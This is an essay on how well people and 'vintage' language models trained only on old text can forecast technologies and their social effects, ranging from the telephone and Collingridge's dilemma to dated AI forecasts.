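People who believe in an unpredictability horizon often accept that engineers can foresee many machines, but doubt that anyone can predict what those machines will do to society. The historian Jill Lepore came to a similar view after reading forecasts that experts made in 1968 about 2018. According to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future* (2018), she found that most of the machines the experts predicted now exist, but that most had "wildly different" consequences from those they expected. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, for example, predicted that people would send pictures and text and operate distant computers almost as widely as they used the telephone, but admitted that he couldn't guess what this would do to the world.

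Wise's study of old American predictions offers some statistical evidence that effects are harder to foresee than technologies, since the predictions about effects did worse. But it doesn't show that this is true at the same lead time. Suppose a forecaster in 1970 expects a device to arrive in 1990 and to change cities by 2010. The forecast about cities is for forty years ahead and the one about the device is for only twenty, so the forecast about cities could easily do worse even if cities were no harder to predict than devices.

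### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known argument that effects are hard to foresee comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, which Collingridge thought was rare. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, change has become "costly and slow".

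Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge's main example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but by then too many other things depended on cars for them to be changed easily. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment.

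The argument combines a claim about foresight with a claim about control, and either could be true without the other. Leaded gasoline shows that people can have a good idea of a harm and still fail to prevent it for decades. Nobody in 1908 could have warned about it, because companies only began selling it in 1923. By 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson was warning that it would slowly poison the public, but the United States didn't start phasing it out until the 1970s.

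Collingridge's claim about foresight is also weaker than it sounds. He wrote that people can't know enough to *warrant* control, and how much they need to know depends on what control costs. If a rule would cost $10 million and prevent $200 million of harm, it is worth adopting when the chance of harm is above 5%. If it would cost $150 million, the chance has to be above 75%. Modestly skilled forecasts might justify the $10 million rule but not the $150 million one, so Collingridge could be right about many policies even if forecasts of effects beat a baseline.

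Collingridge's limit depends on how mature a technology is, so it is neither a rolling horizon nor a wall. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says this is because new technologies are still changing and many of their effects appear only once people use them on a large scale. If this is right, five-year forecasts of a technology's effects should be more accurate when made at a time when half of households own it than when 1% do. Researchers would have to choose such thresholds themselves, because Collingridge was vague about what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*.

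Collingridge's solution was to stop relying on forecasts and choose technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. He thinks foresight comes in degrees. In 1990, for instance, people could predict the consequences of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of gasoline cars, because they had decades of experience with cars. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) makes the compatible point that experience with similar decisions may help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the particular technology.

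### Pool's study of the telephone

In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation paid for retrospective technology assessments, which studied what people could have foreseen about past technologies. The work was meant to improve the assessment of new ones. *A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) studied the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. The study most relevant to foresight is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), in which the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared what people had expected the telephone to do to society with what happened. His group looked for predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War by inventors, businesspeople, journalists and social scientists.

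The share of these predictions that came true would be a poor measure of foresight, because people predicted opposite things and some of them were bound to be right. Elon University's summary lists predictions that the telephone would help the police and that it would help criminals. Some people thought it would build new communities, while others, according to the journalist Graham Rayman, worried that it would stop people from visiting their friends. Pool's group also already knew the outcomes, so hindsight bias could have affected their judgments.

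Pool gave most credit for good forecasts to people who understood both the technology and the market. In 1878, two years after he patented the telephone, Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network in which wires from homes and shops would meet at central offices, and cables would link the offices in different cities. Hardly anyone had used a telephone exchange then. By contrast, the idea that telephones would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone companies or experts on policing.

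Bell had an advantage over outside forecasters because his letter was partly a plan, and his company went on to build the network he described. Social scientists had no such control over the outcome and hardly tried to forecast it. Pool was more troubled by how few serious predictions they had made than by the bad ones.

Elon University also notes that people later predicted nearly the same effects for the internet as they had for the telephone. Many of these predictions may therefore reflect general hopes and fears about new ways to communicate, which people could have expressed without knowing how a telephone works.

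### From the device to its effects

The telephone's history shows roughly where people's foresight ran out.

Forecasters did fairly well at imagining better telephones, but not at predicting when they would arrive. In 1878 the journalist Kate Field predicted that two people hundreds of miles apart would see each other as they talked, but video calls took more than a century to become common. The engineer John J. Carty suggested in 1891 that telephones might one day work without wires. In 1912 the writer S. C. Gilfillan described a "home theatre of 1930", with films and live performances in every home. Television provided something similar about twenty years after that date.

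**Adoption.** People who knew the industry well misjudged how many customers would want a telephone. In 1876 Western Union declined to buy Bell's patents for $100,000, which American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* calls the worst decision in American business history. The company changed its mind within about a year and started a rival telephone company. William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, said in 1878 that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. He was partly right, since Americans had several times as many telephones per person as the British for decades, though people now quote his remark as a blunder.

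Extending the trend wouldn't have worked well either. By Elon University's figures, the number of telephones in Bell's system grew from about 49,000 around 1880 to almost 600,000 in 1900. At that rate, it would have reached about 2.1 million in 1910, but the actual number was 5.8 million. Bell's main patents had expired in 1893 and 1894, and competition from new companies brought prices down.

**Direct uses.** People correctly expected doctors, journalists, the police and fire departments to use telephones, which was fairly easy to predict because these groups already needed to send urgent messages. Predictions of less obvious uses were less accurate. Gilfillan thought people would listen to sold-out operas by telephone, but radio soon broadcast operas more cheaply.

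Even an established use of a technology could decline. Pounds wrote in *The Telephone Idea* (1926) that millions of farm families had emerged from isolation. But the share of American farms with a telephone fell from about 39% in 1920 to 25% in 1940, as farm incomes dropped and many families kept a car instead.

It is hard to say whether anyone correctly predicted the telephone's effects on cities, work and family life. By 1902 some experts argued that telephones made skyscrapers possible, because people in high offices no longer had to come down to do business. Others thought telephones would spread cities out by letting businesses leave the center. American cities then grew both upward and outward, but elevators, steel frames, streetcars and cars also contributed. People were still arguing in the 1920s and 1930s about whether the telephone would damage family life.

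The sociologist Claude Fischer studied how Americans used telephones in this period and concluded in 1992 that nobody could prove the telephone had caused these larger changes. He thought it "did not radically alter American ways of life" and was more like the washing machine than the discovery of fire. If Fischer is right, many forecasters went wrong by expecting a dramatic effect when the actual effect was small.

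Forecasts of distant effects can also fail because they depend on the earlier stages. If a forecaster has a 70% chance of being right about the device, and the same chance at each of three later stages if the earlier ones went as expected, the chance of getting all four right is 24%. But some effects don't depend on a particular device. A person in 1880 who predicted that people would talk to distant relatives much more often would have been right even if Bell's telephone had failed and another design had replaced it.

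### The forecasts for 2025

A more recent set of forecasts covers both devices and social change. In 1997 the futurists Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines published *2025*, based on a three-year project for 18 large organizations. It contains 83 statements about the world in 2025 that they considered highly probable and 24 that they considered slightly less probable.

Hines graded all 107 forecasts in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009). He judged that 71 (66%) were on track, 24 needed a boost, eight were coming soon and four had already happened. He compared his 66% with an earlier review in which Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, found that 23 of 34 forecasts from 1967 had come true after thirty years. The two figures measure different things because Cornish was grading outcomes, while Hines was predicting whether the forecasts would come true.

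Hines could be generous in his grading. The book predicted that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. He wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but still graded the prediction as on track because he expected attitudes to change.

Since 2025 has now passed, it is possible to check the forecasts against what happened. The table shows twelve of the clearer ones.

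| Forecast for 2025 | Hines's grade in 2009 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide broadband network | Already happening | True |
| Useful machine translation of text | On track | True |
| Several trial runs at deflecting an asteroid | On track | One, by NASA in 2022 |
| Fuel cells a predominant way to generate energy | On track | False |
| Hypersonic passenger or cargo planes common | Needs a boost | False |
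| World population of about 8.4 billion | Needs a boost | About 8.2 billion |
| Energy use per person in advanced nations at 66% of 1990 level | On track | False; above 80% in the US |
| Online voting or surveys universal in advanced nations | On track | False |
| A global currency in use | On track | False |
| US Social Security replaced after a likely collapse | On track | False |
| Nuclear contamination worse than Chernobyl | On track | False |
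| Universal national health care in the US | Needs a boost | False |

These twelve forecasts are not a random sample, so they don't give a success rate for the whole book. Six of the eight graded "on track" in 2009 were false, so that grade was a poor guide to what would happen. Hines had marked down the population forecast because the US Census Bureau then expected about 8 billion, but the forecast turned out slightly closer than the Bureau's figure.

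The forecasts of devices in the table did better than the forecasts of social changes, but this is weak evidence that effects are harder to foresee. A global currency and universal health care are political decisions, and it would be odd to call them consequences of a technology. The book's forecast that 40% of the workforce would work outside the traditional office by 2020 or 2025 is a better test. In 2009 Hines thought that the technology was ready and that habit was the main obstacle. In 2019 Americans did well under a tenth of their paid work at home. The COVID-19 pandemic raised the share to more than half in the spring of 2020, and it later settled at a little over a quarter.

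The three futurists were right that the technology would allow a large shift to remote work, but none of their 107 forecasts was about a pandemic in rich countries. They expected epidemics mainly in the poorest countries. It is also unclear whether the 40% forecast came true, because many people, such as nurses and drivers, never worked in a traditional office.

Hines also asked more than a dozen fellow futurists to grade the forecasts on a five-point scale. Their average differed from his by 0.12 points for automation and information technology, compared with 1.17 for international tensions. But the gap was only 0.20 for population, which is as much a social subject as war. People have to interpret a phrase like "worldwide unrest", whereas they can look up birth rates. Some of the apparent difficulty of foreseeing social change may therefore come from vague forecasts.

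### Deciding what counts as a consequence

Forecasters of a device usually specify in advance what to look for, but people often choose the important consequences of a technology afterward. This can make foresight look worse than it was, because once an effect seems obvious, people stop listing it as something anyone had to foresee. Lists of the car's unexpected effects include air pollution and dependence on oil, but rarely the disappearance of horses from city streets, an enormous change that many people in 1908 expected.

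RAND's *The Information Age and the Printing Press* argues that unintended consequences will dominate the information age, as they did after the invention of printing, and will take decades to appear. Its examples from printing include the Protestant Reformation and the discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun. Nobody could reasonably have predicted either from a press in 1450. But printing is one of the most influential inventions in history, so its effects may not be typical of ordinary inventions. Historians can also still argue about how much of the Reformation was caused by printing rather than by Luther's ideas or the politics of German princes.

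Forecasters also miss social changes that no single technology caused. Evans (2017), in *Asking the wrong questions*, recalls that his grandfather predicted much of the modern world but, as a father in the 1950s, could not imagine why his daughter wanted to work. Household appliances and the contraceptive pill may have helped more women take jobs, but so did changes in law, education and attitudes. The grandfather's failure is good evidence that social change is hard to foresee, but much weaker evidence that the consequences of particular technologies are.

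Even when a forecaster predicts an effect, it may be impossible to check the prediction. In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn described how aviation would affect 21 areas of life. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* quotes his prediction that it would probably reduce births "slightly", because some families would buy an aircraft instead of having another child. American births rose by about a quarter over the next decade or so, but that doesn't refute Ogburn, because they might have risen even more without airplanes. The fact that very few families bought an aircraft does count against him.

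The prediction that telephones would take business from the post office has the same problem. The US Post Office handled about 7 billion items in 1900 and 208 billion in 2000, so the prediction looks badly wrong. But telephones may have replaced many letters that people would otherwise have written. The result also depends on when the prediction is checked. Mail volume has fallen a lot since 2000, partly because people send messages on their phones, which Pool could not have taken into account in 1983. According to ibiblio, mobile phones mean that the telephone's effects are still unfolding.

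### What a fair comparison would need

To compare fairly how foreseeable technologies and their effects are, researchers should use forecasts of both by the same people, made in the same year and for the same date. They could start with the collection of forecasts by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, because Arb Research has already labeled each one as about a technology or its effects. They would then have to match the two groups for lead time and specificity.

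Each group also needs its own baseline. For devices, this could be an extrapolation of past trends. For the effects of a new medium, a good baseline would be whatever people had predicted for the previous medium, since a forecaster who says about the internet only what others said about the telephone has shown no particular insight into the internet.

For new forecasts, researchers should ask separately about the device and its effects. Suppose a forecaster gives a device a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and gives a social change a 50% chance if the device arrives and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of the change is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. If researchers record only the 34%, they can't tell whether an error came from misjudging the device or misjudging its effect. Recording the three separate probabilities lets them score the 60% and the 50% if the device arrives.

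But they can't score the 10%, because nobody will see what 2040 would have been like without the device. The difference between 50% and 10% is the effect the forecaster expects the device to have, so that belief remains partly untested. Researchers can get some evidence by asking people to forecast how places that adopt a technology early will differ from similar places that adopt it late, and then comparing those places. This would work for the telephone's effect on visits between farm families, but not for its effect on world peace, which some people also expected it to bring, because there is only one world to observe.

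The researchers should also fix the list of effects at the start. They could choose thirty official statistics, such as births, letters sent, commuting times and burglaries, and ask for a forecast of each one with and without the new technology. Ogburn's 21 areas were close to this, but he did not give numbers. With a fixed list, nobody could later leave out the effects that forecasters got right, and forecasters would get credit for correctly expecting no change.

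If 50% of device forecasts and 35% of effect forecasts come true, researchers need about 170 of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That assumes the forecasts are independent, but forecasts about one technology tend to fail together. Ogburn's would, for example, if they all assumed that families would own aircraft. A few predictions about each of fifty technologies would therefore be much more useful than 170 about the telephone.

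## Testing foresight with language models trained only on old text

People who grade old forecasts already know what happened, and the forecasters rarely gave probabilities. A language model trained only on text from before a certain date could avoid both problems. Researchers could ask it thousands of questions about the decades that followed, get a probability for each, and compare those probabilities with what happened. Hindsight could still influence which questions they ask, but not the forecasts.

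The AI researcher Owain Evans calls such systems "vintage" models. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans imagines models with training cutoffs in Roman times, the Tudor era or the 1960s. Researchers have now built several with cutoffs in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but have hardly begun to test how far ahead these models can forecast.

### What talkie found surprising

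In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States.

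They then took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how surprising talkie found each one. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole sentence. The measure of surprise is:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

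In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark, so "Men land on the Moon" is 20 bytes long. If a model gives that sentence a probability of about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰), its surprise is 20 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If the probability is about one in a billion (1 in 2³⁰), the surprise is 30 bits, or 1.5 bits per byte.

When Levine and colleagues averaged the results by decade, surprise rose after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. They did not claim this meant that talkie had some foresight for about thirty years and none after that. They called the exercise an early attempt and planned better tests of how forecasts get worse at longer lead times, but no results from such tests seem to have appeared yet. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticizes their report for not giving other researchers enough evidence to reproduce the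 experiment.

### Why surprise is a poor measure of foresight

A language model assigns probabilities to sentences, not to the events they describe. "Men land on the Moon" and "Astronauts reach the lunar surface" could describe the same event, but a model trained only on text up to 1930 might assign one a much lower probability than the other.

A similar test on other events shows how much this matters. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how well several models predicted the event descriptions. The table shows the average bits per byte for events before and after each model's cutoff, with lower values meaning better prediction.

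| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 30% |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 42% |

Llama is an ordinary modern model, and the events after its cutoff came at most about two years later. Its surprise still rose by as much as talkie's did over 95 years. This estimate is rough because only 38 events came after Llama's cutoff. But it suggests that most of the increase appears as soon as events are too recent to be in a model's training data, and that the increase is therefore weak evidence of how foresight declines over decades.

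The size of the increase supports the same conclusion. For a 60-byte description, talkie's average surprise rises from about 68 bits to 96. An event carries 0 bits of surprise if a forecaster considered it certain, and 6.6 bits if the forecaster gave it a 1% chance. Even if talkie's probability for an event had fallen from 100% to 1%, that would explain less than a quarter of the 28-bit increase. Much of the rest probably comes from unfamiliar names, small details and new ways of writing.

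Luo and colleagues tested the effect of writing style by rewriting 2,048 questions from HellaSwag in the prose of the 1800s. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible ending to an everyday scene. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40% on the rewritten questions, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie's accuracy hardly changed, so it may handle modern style better than other vintage models. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports that modern models can do worse than random guessing at recognizing long passages of authentic old text, because they assign higher probabilities to modern wording.

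The leveling off is just as ambiguous. It could mean that talkie had reached its horizon, or only that measured surprise couldn't rise much further. A description of an event in 1965 may already contain so many unfamiliar names and words that one from 2005 can't be much more surprising. Talkie can also still predict English spelling and grammar, which limits how surprising any ordinary sentence can be. The mix of events the *New York Times* chose for each decade could affect the curve too.

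### Comparing true events with false ones

A better test would compare each true event with a false one in nearly the same words, so that the effect of new vocabulary on the model's surprise largely cancels out. Suppose the surprise is 40 bits for "The Soviet Union launches the first satellite" and 42 bits for the same sentence about the United States. The model then gives the true version four times the probability of the false one, which amounts to an 80% forecast if these are the only two possibilities. Researchers can compute a Brier score from many such pairs and compare it with a baseline.

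A model might still assign a higher probability to "the United States" because the phrase was more common in its training text. The test can correct for this by including events where "the United States" is the correct answer, such as the first Moon landing. A model that always favors the United States would then get one right and one wrong.

*A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026), which inspired talkie's test, shows how much such corrections can matter. Duderstadt and Helm trained a model on dated American English from 1990 to 2019 and asked it to fill in the name in "President ___ made a speech today" for different years. The model's raw probabilities favored Obama every time. When they instead measured how strongly each name pointed to a given year, the model matched the presidents to their terms. This model had read text from all those years, so the result isn't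 evidence of foresight, but it shows that a model can contain information that isn't apparent from its raw probabilities.

Another problem is that whoever writes the false events knows what happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined a set of forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from later news reports, including altered versions with the opposite answer. Simple classifiers could get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them. Many of the questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

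Questions about official statistics would avoid much of this. The US population grew by about 16% in the 1920s, and at that rate it would have reached about 193 million in 1960. Researchers could ask talkie whether the 1960 figure would be above or below that number (it was 179 million). They could write the same kind of question for hundreds of statistics using only data from before 1931, with each trend serving as a baseline.

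Testing talkie alone could not separate the effect of lead time from the difficulty of a particular period. Every question about 1965 is 35 years ahead for talkie, so poor results could be due to the long lead time or to an unusually unpredictable decade. A family of models with different cutoffs would separate the two. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents vintage models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes one such family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A question about 1950 is 37 years ahead for the earliest model and only four years ahead for the latest. If a rolling horizon of twenty years exists, the latest model should beat the baseline and the earliest should not, and the same pattern should appear for questions about other years.

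### How later text gets into old training data

All of these tests depend on the model having been trained on no text from after its cutoff, which is hard to guarantee. Leakage occurs when later information enters a forecast that is supposed to use only earlier information. When Levine and colleagues asked an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, after the cutoff, and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

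Modern text can get into the training data when library records misdate a document or an old book contains a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their data with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. They also found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. Turning talkie into a chatbot brought in more modern influence, because they used Claude models to judge its answers and to hold practice conversations with it. Tests of foresight should therefore use the version from before this step.

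Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to long-running publications. Their main source sometimes dated a volume by the year its series began. For example, one series on American mineral resources started in 1882, but a later volume described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An early version of the model also contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

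To measure leakage, they asked each model about 1,744 events and had another AI model judge whether the answers contained correct information beyond what was in the question. Answers from the chat version of talkie met this standard for 53% of events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20% and 0.6%.

The models' low recall of later events is weaker evidence against leaks than it seems, because they also failed to recall many earlier events that they should have known. If they recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 2% of the later events had leaked into talkie's training text and 3% into TypewriterLM's. The real shares could be higher, since a leaked event may appear in only one or two documents and be harder to recall, or lower, since some correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

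Even a small leak could hide a horizon. If a model has no foresight but knows the answers to 3% of the questions, its Brier score will be 3% better than the baseline's, a skill of 0.03. If the leak affects all decades equally, that skill will never fall to zero, however far ahead the questions go. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the model what it knows about each subject and leaving out those on which it shows knowledge from after its training cutoff. Owain Evans thinks that eliminating leakage is impossible.

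### Why a modern model cannot pretend not to know

Telling a strong modern model to forecast as if it were 1930 doesn't work as a substitute for training a model only on old text, though it would be much easier. The instruction changes the model's output much more than it changes the information the model draws on.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine modern models forecasting questions from Metaculus. About 200 concerned events before all the models' training cutoffs, and about 275 concerned events after them. The models did much better on the earlier events. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. Human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.23 and 0.24, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the gap.

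Models also scored differently on the same questions depending on their training cutoffs. On events from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended just before it, scored 0.204. The two models scored about the same on events that happened after both models' training data ended.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Li and colleagues found that over 98% of the explanations made no reference to anything after the date in the instruction. Models trained to reason at length made such references slightly less often than the others but had larger gaps between the two groups of questions.

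Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found something similar with economic data and share prices. GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome in 39% of its answers when it was given no date, and in 1% when it was given a past date, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. For example, when told that it was the end of December 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know what Intel's share price would be a month later, but then chose the correct price, $55.51, from four options as its prediction.

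Letting a model search the web for old articles creates another leak. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) tested three models on events that happened after their training. The models could search only pages dated before each forecast, but 17–19% of the reasoning behind the forecasts, weighted by its influence, still relied on later information. Web pages can change without getting a new date, and search engines can rank old pages using later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only results from before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

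*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) closes this leak by giving models a frozen archive of Reddit posts and hiding everything written after the forecast date. It uses questions that prediction markets settled after the models were trained. This is a good way to test short-range forecasts, and its forecasts were dated one day before each market closed. But checking a twenty-year forecast this way would take twenty years, the delay that vintage models are supposed to avoid.

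Tests for leaked knowledge also need a better baseline than random guessing. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models whether US economic growth had been above 2% in particular quarters, giving them only the date. A model trained on text up to 2011 had a discrimination score of 0.60 (0.5 is chance) on quarters from 2012 to 2024. The researchers attribute this to general assumptions about dates and eras that happened to fit the outcomes, and they recommend comparing a model with others that cannot know the answers. Vintage models need a similar check. If GPT-1900 does as well as talkie on questions about the 1950s, talkie's score is not evidence that thirty more years of text helped.

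### What a weak model's failure can show

Talkie is weak by current standards. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it scored 50% on HellaSwag, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Its chat version gave the correct year and some other correct information for only about a third of the events before 1931. If a model can't recall most of the famous events it has read about, its failure to foresee the 1960s is poor evidence that the 1960s were unforeseeable. A stronger model might do better with the same text.

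Part of the weakness comes from the quality of the text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary computer transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They are building a better transcription system and think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

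For now, researchers should first check whether a vintage model can forecast a year or two ahead. If talkie can't beat a simple baseline for 1931 and 1932, we can learn almost nothing from its failure on 1960. Qian and colleagues had this problem with several small models trained up to fixed dates. The models' accuracy was close to chance both before and after their cutoffs, so the comparison could not be used to judge what they had learned or could foresee.

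Comparing models of different sizes would be more informative. If larger models forecast better both five and thirty years ahead, that would suggest the smaller ones had not reached a fundamental limit. If larger models kept improving at five years but stayed no better than the baseline at thirty, that would be some evidence for a horizon between the two, though a different method might still beat the baseline at thirty years.

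The closest published result on how forecasting skill changes with lead time comes from models that forecast series of numbers instead of reading text. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) tests such models, with yearly training cutoffs, on financial data. Compared with predicting the historical average, one small model reduced the average squared error by 3% one month ahead and by 15% six months ahead. These lead times are far too short to test a horizon of decades.

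If talkie's thirty-year forecasts were reliably more accurate than extrapolations of past trends, and researchers could rule out leakage, the result would refute a thirty-year unpredictability horizon for the subjects tested. It would also show that the published English text of 1930 contained enough information to make such forecasts.

Levine and colleagues also suggest testing whether vintage models can come up with later inventions, such as the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. This would bear on Popper's claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, but it would test invention more than forecasting. If a model used the science of 1930 to work out how to make a photocopier, that would show that the idea could be derived from what was known then, but not that anyone could have foreseen when photocopiers would arrive or how they would change office work.

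## How dated forecasts about AI have fared

AI is a good test case because people have made dated forecasts about it since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. The early forecasts were mostly about when machines would match human intelligence. Since about 2021, forecasters have also made much more precise forecasts, such as the score the best AI system would get on a particular test by the following June.

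### Predicted dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after their prediction, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

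Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped people predict when AI would arrive. The experts' disagreement is strong evidence that many of them were far off, since dates that far apart can't all be nearly right. Their predictions also resembled earlier ones that had failed, but this is weaker evidence, because someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 may still be right even though someone who said it in 1970 was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

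A forecaster's credentials could even be misleading. In 1955 the organizers of the Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, expected a small group of scientists to make significant progress in one summer. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, argued that AI would soon run into trouble. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) think that the Dartmouth group should have seemed much more reliable at the time, but Dreyfus was closer to the truth.

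In 1993, Vernor Vinge forecast that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, but he deserves little credit for that, because anyone who ruled out superhuman AI for the next 12 years would have been right in every year from 1950 to at least 2014. His forecast that it would arrive by 2030 was much bolder, and that deadline is still four years away.

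In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers, who as a group gave AI a 50% chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT could do this in late 2022. Researchers in another survey in mid-2022, only months before ChatGPT's release, still expected this to take years, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

The dates that researchers give for human-level AI are less stable. The combined forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey's combined forecast for machines that could do every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

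### Forecasts and outcomes since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind of how AI systems would score on several benchmarks, or standard tests. The main ones were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Steinhardt (2023) graded those forecasts, along with his own and several others, in *AI forecasting two years in*.

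In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast AI progress and several global dangers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have come due. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's monthly panel of 339 experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 survey respondents, many of them junior AI professionals, made roughly a year ahead.

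In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the future. He then co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

The table also includes forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

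| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Lead time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | No superhuman AI before 2005 | 12 years | Right |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman AI by 2030 | 37 years | Open |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Good high-school essays by 2026 | 10 years | 2022 |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Expert play at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | 4 years | Nearly reached in 2022 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 10 months | 50.3% |
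| Hypermind, July 2022 | 72.5% on MMLU by June 2023 | 11 months | 86.4% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 3 years | Happened in July 2025 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | 3 years | Happened in July 2025 |
| Epoch AI's survey | 40% on FrontierMath, a very hard math test, by the end of 2025 | 1 year | 40.7% |
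| Epoch AI's survey | $16 billion in yearly revenue for three AI companies by the end of 2025 | 1 year | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 3–4 months | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $18 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI by the end of 2025 | 8 months | About $20 billion |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 20% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | 5 years | Two solved in 2026, not yet official |
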